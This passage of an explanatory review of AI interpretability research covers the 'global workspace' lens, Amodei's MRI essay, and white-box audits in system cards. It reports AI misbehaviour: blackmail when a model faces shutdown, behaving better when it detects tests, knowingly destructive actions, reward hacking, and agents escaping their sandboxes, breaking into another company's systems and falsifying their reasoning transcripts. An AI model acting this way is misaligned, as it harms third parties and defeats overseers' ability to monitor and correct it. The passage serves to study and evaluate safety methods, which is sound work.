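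The interactive demonstration, hosted by the interpretability website Neuronpedia, let people try the lens on open models. In one example, a Qwen model was asked not to think about ocean creatures while it copied a sentence, and according to the caption, it didn't. A reader pointed out that Claude models in the paper often failed at this. The demonstration's creator replied that one of the paper's authors had found that the effect varied with the wording, and that the website showed only the top eight words at each position. Another reader repeated the Spanish-to-French swap and found that the continuation sometimes switched to French too, contrary to the paper's main result. A single attempt proves little, but the demonstration let users find such exceptions themselves, which a video does not allow.

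### How the press used "conscious" and "thoughts"

Axios put the most important caveat, that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything, near the top of its report. It also counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper and noted that the company does not call its models conscious. The count reflects the theme's prominence but is poor evidence of overclaiming, because the paper is very long, compares its results with several theories of consciousness, and uses the word in disclaimers as well as in claims.

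Axios was less accurate about the J-space itself, which it described as "a separate area" that Claude uses to plan. Its report gave no success rates and quoted no outside experts, although Anthropic had published commentaries from some the same day.

Four days later the technology site Tom's Hardware ran Martindale (2026), *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*. The headline attributes the claim to the company and puts "thoughts" in quotation marks. This is more careful than Anthropic's post, which referred to reading "hidden thoughts" without quotation marks. But the headline also describes models as "observed to have a global workspace", which presents the idea as an observation when it was an interpretation that experts were still debating.

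### What the invited experts accepted

In his review, Nanda assessed four claims separately. He was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and that the new lens is better than the logit lens at finding it. He was somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice, mainly for suggesting explanations that other methods can check. He gave no strong opinion on the claim in the paper's title, that this working memory resembles a global workspace, and considered it the least interesting of the four.

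Of the safety cases, Nanda was very impressed by the prompt injection and by the model that exploited its graders. The company post's section on misbehaviour instead features the blackmail scenario, the edited score file and the coding model. Nanda did not consider the score file strong evidence of practical use, and he suspected that the coding model's misalignment was easy to detect anyway.

Anthropic also invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they called the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research" but wrote that one central feature, ignition, "remains to be fully demonstrated". In the brain, a stimulus at the edge of awareness either sets off a sudden, widespread response or fades away.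 Information should enter a workspace in Claude in a similar all-or-nothing way.

Dehaene and Naccache's first draft prompted new experiments. In one, the researchers blended the model's input for two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation varied with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model it settled close to the activation for one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed this result and proposed further tests borrowed from studies of human patients. They also listed differences between Claude and humans that more experiments on the J-space will not remove. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and its activations lack the self-sustaining loops found in the brain. These reservations are more persuasive because the two neuroscientists have an interest in the success of their own theory.

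The same collection includes a commentary by Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems. They distinguished between a set of representations that a model can report and reason with, a unified stream of such representations, and a full global workspace with specialised modules and broadcasting. They found strong evidence for the set and some signs of a stream, but not enough to convince them that a stream exists. They did not object to the name "global workspace", but warned that many readers would take it to mean a single piece of machinery. They considered the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research had yet produced, but remained highly uncertain whether such models have experiences.

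### Hoel's objection

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who was not one of the invited commentators, argued in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that the company had based its measure on the thing it wanted to explain. The lens selects patterns by how much they dispose a model to say a word, so the model's ability to report them is unsurprising. If consciousness just is the information available for report, a theory can never be wrong about which reports reflect it. Hoel regarded the logit lens result as confirmation because the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what a model is about to say, captured much of the same structure.

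This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the J-space to detect consciousness. It is less serious for the experiments on reasoning, because nothing in the construction of the lens guarantees that replacing "spider" with "ant" will produce "6". Hoel anticipated this point and argued that information available for report would naturally be useful for reasoning too, but a model can also use information that the lens does not show. When Claude continued a text with regular line breaks, it kept track of the line length without any numbers appearing in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

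Hoel also questioned the boundaries of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues had compared how the word-linked directions relate to one another at different layers of Sonnet 4.5, and found three blocks. They placed the workspace in the middle block and treated the last as preparation for output. They acknowledged that this late boundary was "somewhat post-hoc", that the blocks were less distinct in some other models, and that sampling only some layers had made the divisions look sharper than they were. Hoel cited another person's early analysis of open models, which showed no such clean division, but cautioned that it was not an exact replication. If the pattern is peculiar to one Claude model, the title's phrase "in Language Models" is too broad.

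His broader complaint was that the publicity implied that experience was the only thing language models still lacked. Anthropic's disclaimer fairly answers part of this. The company wrote that its experiments do not show that Claude has experiences, and doubted that any experiment could settle the matter. It was much bolder about access consciousness, claiming that researchers can now distinguish Claude's deliberate decisions from automatic ones, and that a mental workspace appears to be "a general solution" that intelligent systems arrive at. The evidence for a general solution comes from brains and a small number of language models, all trained on text that people wrote.

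### Tests on other models

Nanda and two junior researchers received an advance draft and tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda wrote that they had replicated the core claims, but the results of individual experiments were mixed. Experiments on concepts in different languages and on misspelled words worked well. Telling the model what to think about had moderate success, and swapping the item it was about to name had a weak effect in the right direction. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thought could be due to errors by his team or to a less capable model.

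The result for two-step questions is the most relevant to the spider example. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda attributed this to the questions being too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris. A model might combine a general sense of "French" with "capital city" to reach "Paris" without first identifying France. The comparison of depths is evidence against this explanation in Claude, but his team could not rule it out in Qwen.

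A self-described beginner reported that the new lens failed completely on two much smaller and older models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in the first model and at 22 of 23 in the second. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported the same weakness in Claude, where their lens was the worst of the three they compared at predicting the next token. They considered this a strength because they wanted to see the steps before the output. The beginner's other result counts more against the new lens, which also did worse at predicting words further ahead, a task its design should favour. Neither test measured whether the lens could detect unspoken steps in reasoning, and Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether small models have a workspace at all.

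Another reader tested whether the lens could distinguish a model silently following a hint from one working out the answer itself. The reader gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and discarded every case in which the model mentioned the hint. On 282 new cases, the lens did no better than a simple count of words in the model's written response. The reader still thought the lens was good for generating hypotheses, which matches Nanda's assessment, and pointed out that the test covered one behaviour in one small model.

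These tests were possible because Anthropic published its code and helped provide a public tool. The invited commentaries also gave critics detailed objections from the first day. Outsiders still cannot run the lens on Claude, whose weights are private, so only Anthropic can check the strongest results. Hoel also complained that the company had not released enough detail for a full replication.

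## Executive essays and the comparison with an MRI scan

While a company post usually announces one set of findings, an executive's essay can draw on several years of research to argue for a course of action, and readers may struggle to tell the research results from the writer's hopes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that people need to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He compared the tool he had in mind to an MRI scanner.

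### Amodei's argument

Amodei starts the essay by admitting that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chose one word over another or made a mistake. He calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

Amodei traced several dangers to this opacity. Developers cannot rule out that training has produced a model inclined to deceive people or seek power. He thought questioning the model was little help, for the same reason that asking people whether they are terrorists is unreliable. Researchers had seen models deceive only in somewhat artificial experiments, so the debate relied on theory. Amodei thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence. Opacity also causes everyday problems. For example, developers find jailbreaks only by trying them, and lenders cannot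 use a model for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain.

Amodei's optimism came from recent research on features and circuits. He felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", but conceded that a gap remained between theory and practical value. To help close it, Anthropic had run an exercise in which one team hid a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools.

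The long-term goal was a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie and weak defences against jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI to diagnose a disease and then monitor its treatment.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast was slower, and he would "bet strongly" on a true MRI for AI within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the MRI might come too late.

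He therefore asked companies and scientists to do more interpretability research. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, because a lead of one or two years would give democracies time to improve interpretability tools before building the most powerful AI. He did not want governments to mandate the scans themselves, since it was "not even clear" what such a law should require.

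### Results, forecasts and hopes

The essay moves between these quickly, so it helps to set its main statements side by side.

| Statement in the essay | Status | Kind of claim | Support in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet | Result | Existence | Overstated, since only about 12 million were live |
| Raising one feature made a model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge | Result | Causal | Strong, for that feature |
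| Circuits show the steps in a model's thinking | Result | Causal | Good for selected prompts |
| Researchers have found a small fraction of a model's concepts | Estimate | Coverage | Consistent with the research |
| Some teams made productive use of interpretability tools | Result | Usefulness | No comparison with the same teams working without the tools |
| Interpretability will reliably detect most problems by 2027 | Goal | Usefulness, with some assurance | None yet |
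| A true MRI for AI will exist within 5–10 years | Forecast | Assurance | Amodei's judgement of the trend |

The essay's figure of 30 million includes dead features and is more than double the number of working ones. Amodei used it to show that only a small fraction of "a billion or more" concepts had been found, so the lower, correct figure would have strengthened his point.

He was less careful about circuits, writing that a year earlier "we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network" and that "today we can". He acknowledged that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of the millions they expected to exist, but he did not mention that the method did not satisfactorily explain how the model handled most prompts.

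The 2027 goal is hard to test as worded because auditors don't know how many problems a model has. If they find eight, they have found most of the problems if two remain, but very few if two hundred do. Researchers can instead plant flaws and count how many the auditors find, but the result may not apply to flaws that arise naturally. Even a tool that met the goal would not show that a model is safe, because a single problem it missed could be dangerous.

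### How far the MRI comparison holds

In an MRI scanner, the patient lies in a strong magnetic field while radio pulses disturb hydrogen nuclei, mostly in the body's water and fat. The nuclei give off a faint signal as they settle. The signal's timing differs between tissues, so a computer can use it to build a detailed picture of the anatomy.

Functional MRI (fMRI) uses the same kind of scanner to take a series of images sensitive to oxygen in the blood. When part of the brain becomes more active, it receives more oxygen-rich blood over the next few seconds. The scanner therefore detects activity indirectly and after a delay, and its signal is averaged over the many neurons in each small block of tissue, called a voxel.

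A language model's weights are the closest thing it has to anatomy. Its developers have all of them but lack a way to read them. Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

Interpretability tools mostly record activity, so fMRI is a closer comparison than ordinary MRI, and Kahn had made that comparison a month before the essay. It is also less flattering. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites criticism that fMRI has had little clinical relevance, and research in which different groups analysed the same fMRI data and reached different results. Amodei's image of a doctor diagnosing a disease carries authority because hospitals rely on ordinary MRI.

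Doctors who read a scan know what a healthy body looks like, because people share the same basic anatomy. Each model learns its own internal arrangement, so nobody has a comparable reference image of a healthy model. Even the list of features found in one model changes with the size of the autoencoder used to find them.

Doctors can also consult studies of how often a scan misses a disease or raises a false alarm. Suppose a scan for AI models flags 90% of those with a hidden goal and 5% of those without one. If 10 models in every 1,000 have a hidden goal, the scan flags 9 of those and about 50 of the other 990, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. A developer who did not know these rates could not tell how seriously to take an alarm or how reassuring a clean scan should be.

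Studies of error rates depend on diagnoses that doctors can confirm independently, such as by examining tissue after surgery. Researchers can confirm a model's hidden goal independently only if they planted it themselves. Anthropic committed in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to checking its assessment methods on intentionally misaligned models.

Repeated scanning raises another difficulty, which Amodei discussed only in a footnote. If developers keep adjusting a model's training until the warning disappears, they may produce a model that passes the scan but still has the problem. A tumour does not change its appearance in response to earlier scans. Amodei advised companies to treat interpretability like a secret exam, avoid training models directly on its results, and consult it sparingly during any single training run. This advice limits how much developers can use the cycle of scan, treatment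 and scan that he described in the main text.

In other respects, models are much easier to study than brains. Researchers who have the weights can record every activation exactly, without the delay of the blood-flow signal used in functional MRI. They can change one activation, run the same sentence again and compare the results, as in the experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant". They can also scramble a copy of the network to see what results their methods give when there is nothing to find.

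### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using analysis methods common at the time, they found voxels in its brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations.

The cause was a statistical mistake. Analysts test every voxel separately. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 10,000 voxels with no real activity will produce about 500 false positives. One standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005 and makes even one false positive unlikely. The researchers left out this kind of correction to make their point.

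*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and, without a correction, found patterns in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe trained on the activations also did better than guessing. A likely reason is that a random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and the probe can learn which words go with bad reviews.

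The paper also collects similar findings by other teams. Sparse autoencoders have produced apparently interpretable features from untrained language models. Maps that highlight the parts of an image a model supposedly relied on can look just as plausible after the model's weights are randomised. These results especially weaken existence claims, because a feature with a sensible label may reflect a pattern in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

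Correcting for multiple tests fixes only the simplest cases, because some effects are far larger than chance would produce but no larger than those in a random network. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the model. With 20 copies, the probability that the real model outscores them all by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This test requires few resources, and neuroscientists cannot do anything similar with a person's brain.

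The steering results are in less danger, since no push could make a random network write fluently about a bridge. But causal methods have a problem of their own, which is that several explanations may fit equally well. The paper proposes scoring an explanation $e$ by its average error on a stated range of questions about the model:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(M),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

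Here $\mu$ is the mix of questions, such as what the model $M$ would output if someone switched off a feature. The experiment gives the true answer $q(M)$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer predicted from the explanation, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. If two incompatible explanations tie for the lowest score, the evidence does not favour either, and the researchers should report both.

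Suppose a model refuses a request whenever component A or component B is active, and both are active on every harmful request. One team keeps only A, sees the model refuse, and announces that A is the refusal mechanism. Another team does the same with B. Both experiments are sound, but a developer who disabled A to control refusals would see no change. The teams would have to disable A and B separately and then together to discover the redundancy.

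The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate ideas, from these demands. A diagnostic scanner would have no such excuse.

### What the press led with

Several headlines about Amodei's essay promised understanding by 2027:

- TechCrunch's *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models* continued with the words "by 2027".
- ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* added that Anthropic's chief executive "aims to understand AI models by 2027".
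- Tech Newsday's *Anthropic Aims to Demystify AI Black Boxes by 2027* used the date too.
- Dataconomy (2025) had Anthropic wanting to "decode" AI by then.

The goal was to detect most problems in a model, which requires much less than understanding how the model works, just as a smoke alarm can reliably detect fires without identifying their causes. The headlines replaced this practical goal with one about how much of a model researchers would understand, and implied that the earlier of Amodei's two dates applied to everything he hoped for.

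The articles themselves were more balanced than their headlines. TechCrunch opened with how little researchers understand, and ITdaily with a warning that models are not transparent enough. Dataconomy gave a more realistic timetable, reporting that brain scans for AI could take five to ten years.

ZME Science also led with the admission that even the people building AI do not understand how it works. Its account of the hidden-flaw exercise was less accurate. Amodei had written only that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, and that the exercise gave Anthropic practical experience. ZME Science reported that teams succeeded "especially when using interpretability tools" and that Amodei called this a breakthrough moment. It also mentioned the 2027 goal but not his longer forecast.

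### Salvaggio's criticism of the "black box"

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, argued that the AI industry gains from appearing to understand too little about its systems, whereas critics usually accuse AI companies of claiming to understand too much. He accepted that Amodei was accurate, in context, about the inner workings of neural networks, but objected to the wider use of the phrase "black box". He argued that it makes the systems seem more mysterious than they are and creates "useful confusion" about what people can know.

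Salvaggio argued that much of what the public needs to know is not mysterious. Companies choose their training data, write the hidden instructions that accompany users' messages, and decide how to filter the output. They could publish all of this now, and he called the remaining secrecy "just a policy decision". Earlier campaigners against "black boxes" wanted to know what information banks were using to automate loan decisions, and did not need an account of every neuron to hold the banks responsible.

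Salvaggio's example was a test in which Claude Opus 4 was given information that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model wrote blackmail threats in 84% of cases. Salvaggio was not surprised, because the prompt set up a story and the model continued it. "We know how that part works," he wrote of models generating text similar to their prompts.

His argument is weakest here. In a similar scenario, the unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail. The general account that models continue their prompts is consistent with either outcome, so it does not predict which one will occur. Differences in training presumably explain the change, but publishing the training data would not show which difference mattered or whether the improvement would last outside a test. Experiments on the model's activations showed that part of its good behaviour depended on signs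 of a test, which disclosure alone could not have revealed.

Henry's distinction between two meanings of "black box" helps separate the sound part of the criticism from the rest. At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience who fully understands how modern AI works, then answered on a slide that AIs are black boxes and no one does. Henry agreed that no one fully understands them, but objected that "black box" also implies nobody can look inside. People who hold a model's weights can look inside. Customers who only send it text cannot, because companies keep the weights private, which is a policy decision of the kind Salvaggio describes.

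Ignorance also does not excuse a company from responsibility. Amodei used that ignorance to argue for caution and disclosure rules, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to avoid accountability. But the disclosure he proposed covers safety and security practices, not the training data or hidden instructions that Salvaggio most wanted published.

Amodei has also been open about a commercial motive. In the essay, he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations for decisions. Earlier in 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he had said that interpretability brought no commercial value in its first four years and described it as a public good.

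### What executives and companies have said since

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more reassuring point in a remark that Salvaggio quotes, saying that we don't understand people's brains neuron by neuron either, yet we can ask people to explain why they think something. Amodei's comparison with questioning a terrorist is a good answer to this when the worry is deception. But a model's account of its own method can be wrong even without deception, as Claude's explanation of how it did addition was.

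By autumn 2026 Altman was also interested in a more ambitious kind of interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that he took a particular interest in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata during OpenAI's talks with the company about a possible acquisition or partnership. Cammarata had argued in a 26,000-word post that neural networks may be less tangled than they look. In an early image-recognition model, a neuron that responded to both cars and cats turned out to be detecting a V shape common to both.

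*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one enthusiast called the post a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gave the public an unrealistic picture, and said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure is best read as a strong opinion, since there is no agreed way to calculate such a percentage, but one neuron in an old image model is still weak evidence about today's language models.

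Anthropic's public commitments are now narrower than those in the essay. In the May 2026 version of its roadmap, the company set a target of 1 October 2026 for assessments of its models that "incorporate findings from our interpretability research". The published roadmap does not include the 2027 detection goal, but Anthropic may not have abandoned that goal, because the roadmap covers only some of its priorities and the company removed sensitive material before publishing it.

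Anthropic was more pessimistic when it addressed investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its first public sale of shares, includes a long list of risks. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reported a warning that the company's models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" as a result.

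The warning concerns measurement in general, not just interpretability, and companies have legal reasons to tell investors about everything that might go wrong. Even so, it describes the race in Amodei's essay with the models pulling ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing was not pessimistic enough and that Anthropic had treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem in order to sound like a normal company.

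The researchers have also changed their aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, which is close to Amodei's hope for a scanner that would "fully reveal" a model's workings. Over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. One reason Lindsey gave was the growing need for such work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text see less of how it reaches its answers.

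## What interpretability has contributed to safety checks on models

Before releasing a model, an AI company tests it for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, a tendency to act against its developers' intentions. It publishes the results in a report called a system card. Most of these tests are "black-box", meaning testers look only at what the model writes and does. Interpretability researchers add "white-box" tests, which examine the model's activations. On its interpretability team's page, Anthropic writes that its techniques "allow us to understand models' inner workings in plain language" and so make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. By December 2026 white-box tests were a regular part of Anthropic's audits. They had helped explain particular behaviours, but were still far from the general scan for hidden problems that Amodei had described.

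### The 2025 auditing game

Amodei's example of practical value, the exercise with a hidden flaw, matches a study that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. The researchers taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, the automated systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model learned to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, including things the researchers had never rewarded, and it hid this aim when asked.

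Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to reveal that aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it.

The fourth team's failure does not show how much interpretability helped, because that team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The data were also unusually revealing, since they included documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. A clearer test would give every team the data but let only some teams use interpretability tools.

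Google DeepMind's interpretability team nevertheless considered the game a good test of whether researchers understand a model, because the investigators must find an answer that someone else already knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later made a similar task harder by withholding the training data from AI auditors. Natural language autoencoders clearly helped, but auditors who had them still failed at least 85% of the time.

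### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean result in Anthropic's 2025 alignment tests said little about how it would behave elsewhere, because the model was good at recognising tests. In his December 2025 talk, Nanda explained how the company's researchers found the direction for test awareness that they used to steer it. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and on one such as "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference:

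$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}$$

When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

This is causal evidence that the clean result depended partly on the model's internal state during the tests, but it is weaker evidence about the real rate of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers noted that it is hard to confirm that such a change works by reducing suspicion and not through a side effect, such as making the model less careful in general. The true rate could also be higher than 8%, because the steering only partly suppressed test awareness. The same researchers described the problem as partially mitigated, which is more accurate than their statement in the next sentence that interpretability researchers "were able to fix it".

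Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The experiment mainly changed how much anyone should trust the company's other tests of the model, which is valuable even without a reliable estimate of the true rate.

### System cards in 2026

White-box tests were more directly useful in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they helped researchers trace replies in the wrong language to bad training examples. The researchers confirmed this by finding such examples in the data, and Anthropic released the model.

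In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card's alignment assessment, researchers regularly found internal patterns related to concealment and rule violation when the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them.

Anthropic had also introduced a 24-hour testing period before staff could use the model in tools that let it act on its own. Members of the interpretability, alignment and security teams ran about 12 assessments in parallel, so interpretability researchers had a role in deciding whether staff could use the model this way. The assessments found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but this result gave false reassurance because the testing missed the model's most concerning behaviours.

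Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that interpretability analyses indicated the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. Testers could see the actions without interpretability, but the analyses could help them choose a remedy. Clearer rules might help a model that had misunderstood what it was allowed to do, but would probably do less for one that recognised the rule and broke it anyway.

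"Aware" may still be too strong a word. In an earlier test of Opus 4.6, explanations mentioned deception when the model seemed only to be registering that its calculator had given a wrong answer. A pattern related to rule-breaking could likewise show only that the model represents the rule, not that it weighed the rule and decided to ignore it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and disclosed the behaviour.

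In September, Anthropic became more worried about misalignment for a different reason, the observed behavior of models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, raised the rated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It released this model too.

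### The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next release on 9 November. The system card included a white-box measure of test awareness, which cheema (2026) examined in detail in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal readings connected test awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

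As cheema pointed out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the other audit results for its effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 43% of the time, the measured rate will be $0.57 \times 2\%$, or about 1.1%. That would be a modest underestimate, but the error could be much larger if the model is most suspicious in the scenarios where it would otherwise misbehave most often.

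*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a rough idea of the effect from a simple black-box experiment. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and came from a few days' work, and telling a model about a test may affect it differently from letting it notice one. Still, they suggest that the omission cheema identified is important.

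Anthropic has not published a rule for how much interpretability evidence should count in a release decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company collects a lot of data and then judges the risk by "vibes", although he thought most of the resulting decisions were good. He tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low. No interpretability finding is publicly known to have stopped one of these releases.

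### Investigating incidents

Interpretability can also help after something has gone wrong. Nanda gave the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might have been confused, and he thought people would not respond properly without a rigorous account of what had happened and why. Anthropic's team has put considerable effort into investigations of this kind. Lindsey cites its work on cybersecurity incidents involving Claude and on an incident during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. He writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

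Investigators had much less to work with after a more serious incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test there escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) noted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with a message board the agents had used. The agents had looked into ways of faking or deleting these transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of those it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

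Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry saw this as a missed opportunity, but conceded that tools for studying such a long and complicated episode are immature. A simpler safeguard might have been enough, since OpenAI reported that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running.

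Some researchers are developing internal monitors for similar behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The headline attributes knowledge to models, but the sentence below it reports "a clear internal signal" that accompanies the behaviour, which is closer to what a probe can show. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be especially useful.

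### Two teams change their aims

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained its turn to "pragmatic interpretability", partly by criticizing its own work. It said that ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had made disappointing progress, and that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and take actions. During much of 2024, the team had tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. It later found the improvements hard to interpret, because zero error would have been excellent but nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered for the tool's usefulness.

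The researchers now start from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently under test. They then choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that should reflect progress towards the goal. They add complicated methods only if simple ones fail. They warned that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by recognising statements like "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception.

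More capable models were another reason for the change. They had begun to show behaviours that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as cheating on tests and recognising evaluations. The team thought most additional researchers would achieve more by working on practical problems, though it did not call ambitious work useless.

Responses to Google DeepMind's post were divided. One commenter objected that major scientific discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The new approach looked to this commenter like giving up on a full solution to misalignment. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. A long-standing sceptic thanked the team for changing course publicly but considered the disappointment entirely foreseeable. The team left some room for curiosity by recommending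 short exploratory projects followed by a practical test, but that would still exclude research whose value takes many years to appear.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, but Lindsey emphasised the need for practical work more than disappointment with the old aim. One reason was the growing number of real incidents, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another was concern that written reasoning is becoming less informative. As examples, Lindsey cited Mythos 5.2 and an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants to improve white-box monitoring before black-box methods get worse. The team also continues basic research, including on how training shapes a model's later behaviour.

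### Nanda's argument about deception

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), published soon after Amodei's essay, questioned the case for relying on interpretability. Many safety researchers reasoned that a sophisticated deceptive model could give testers the answers they wanted, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda had once believed this too, but came to think the argument held black-box methods to a strict standard while ignoring equally serious problems with interpretability.

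Interpretability can provide evidence that a model has a mechanism for deception, but it is harder to show that the model has none, because researchers may have missed it. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be confident. A reader suggested running only the part that researchers understood. Another replied that even the best explanations covered only about 20–50% of the small parts of a model they were meant to explain. Nanda added that even if an explanation seemed complete, something could still be hidden in the exact values of the features.

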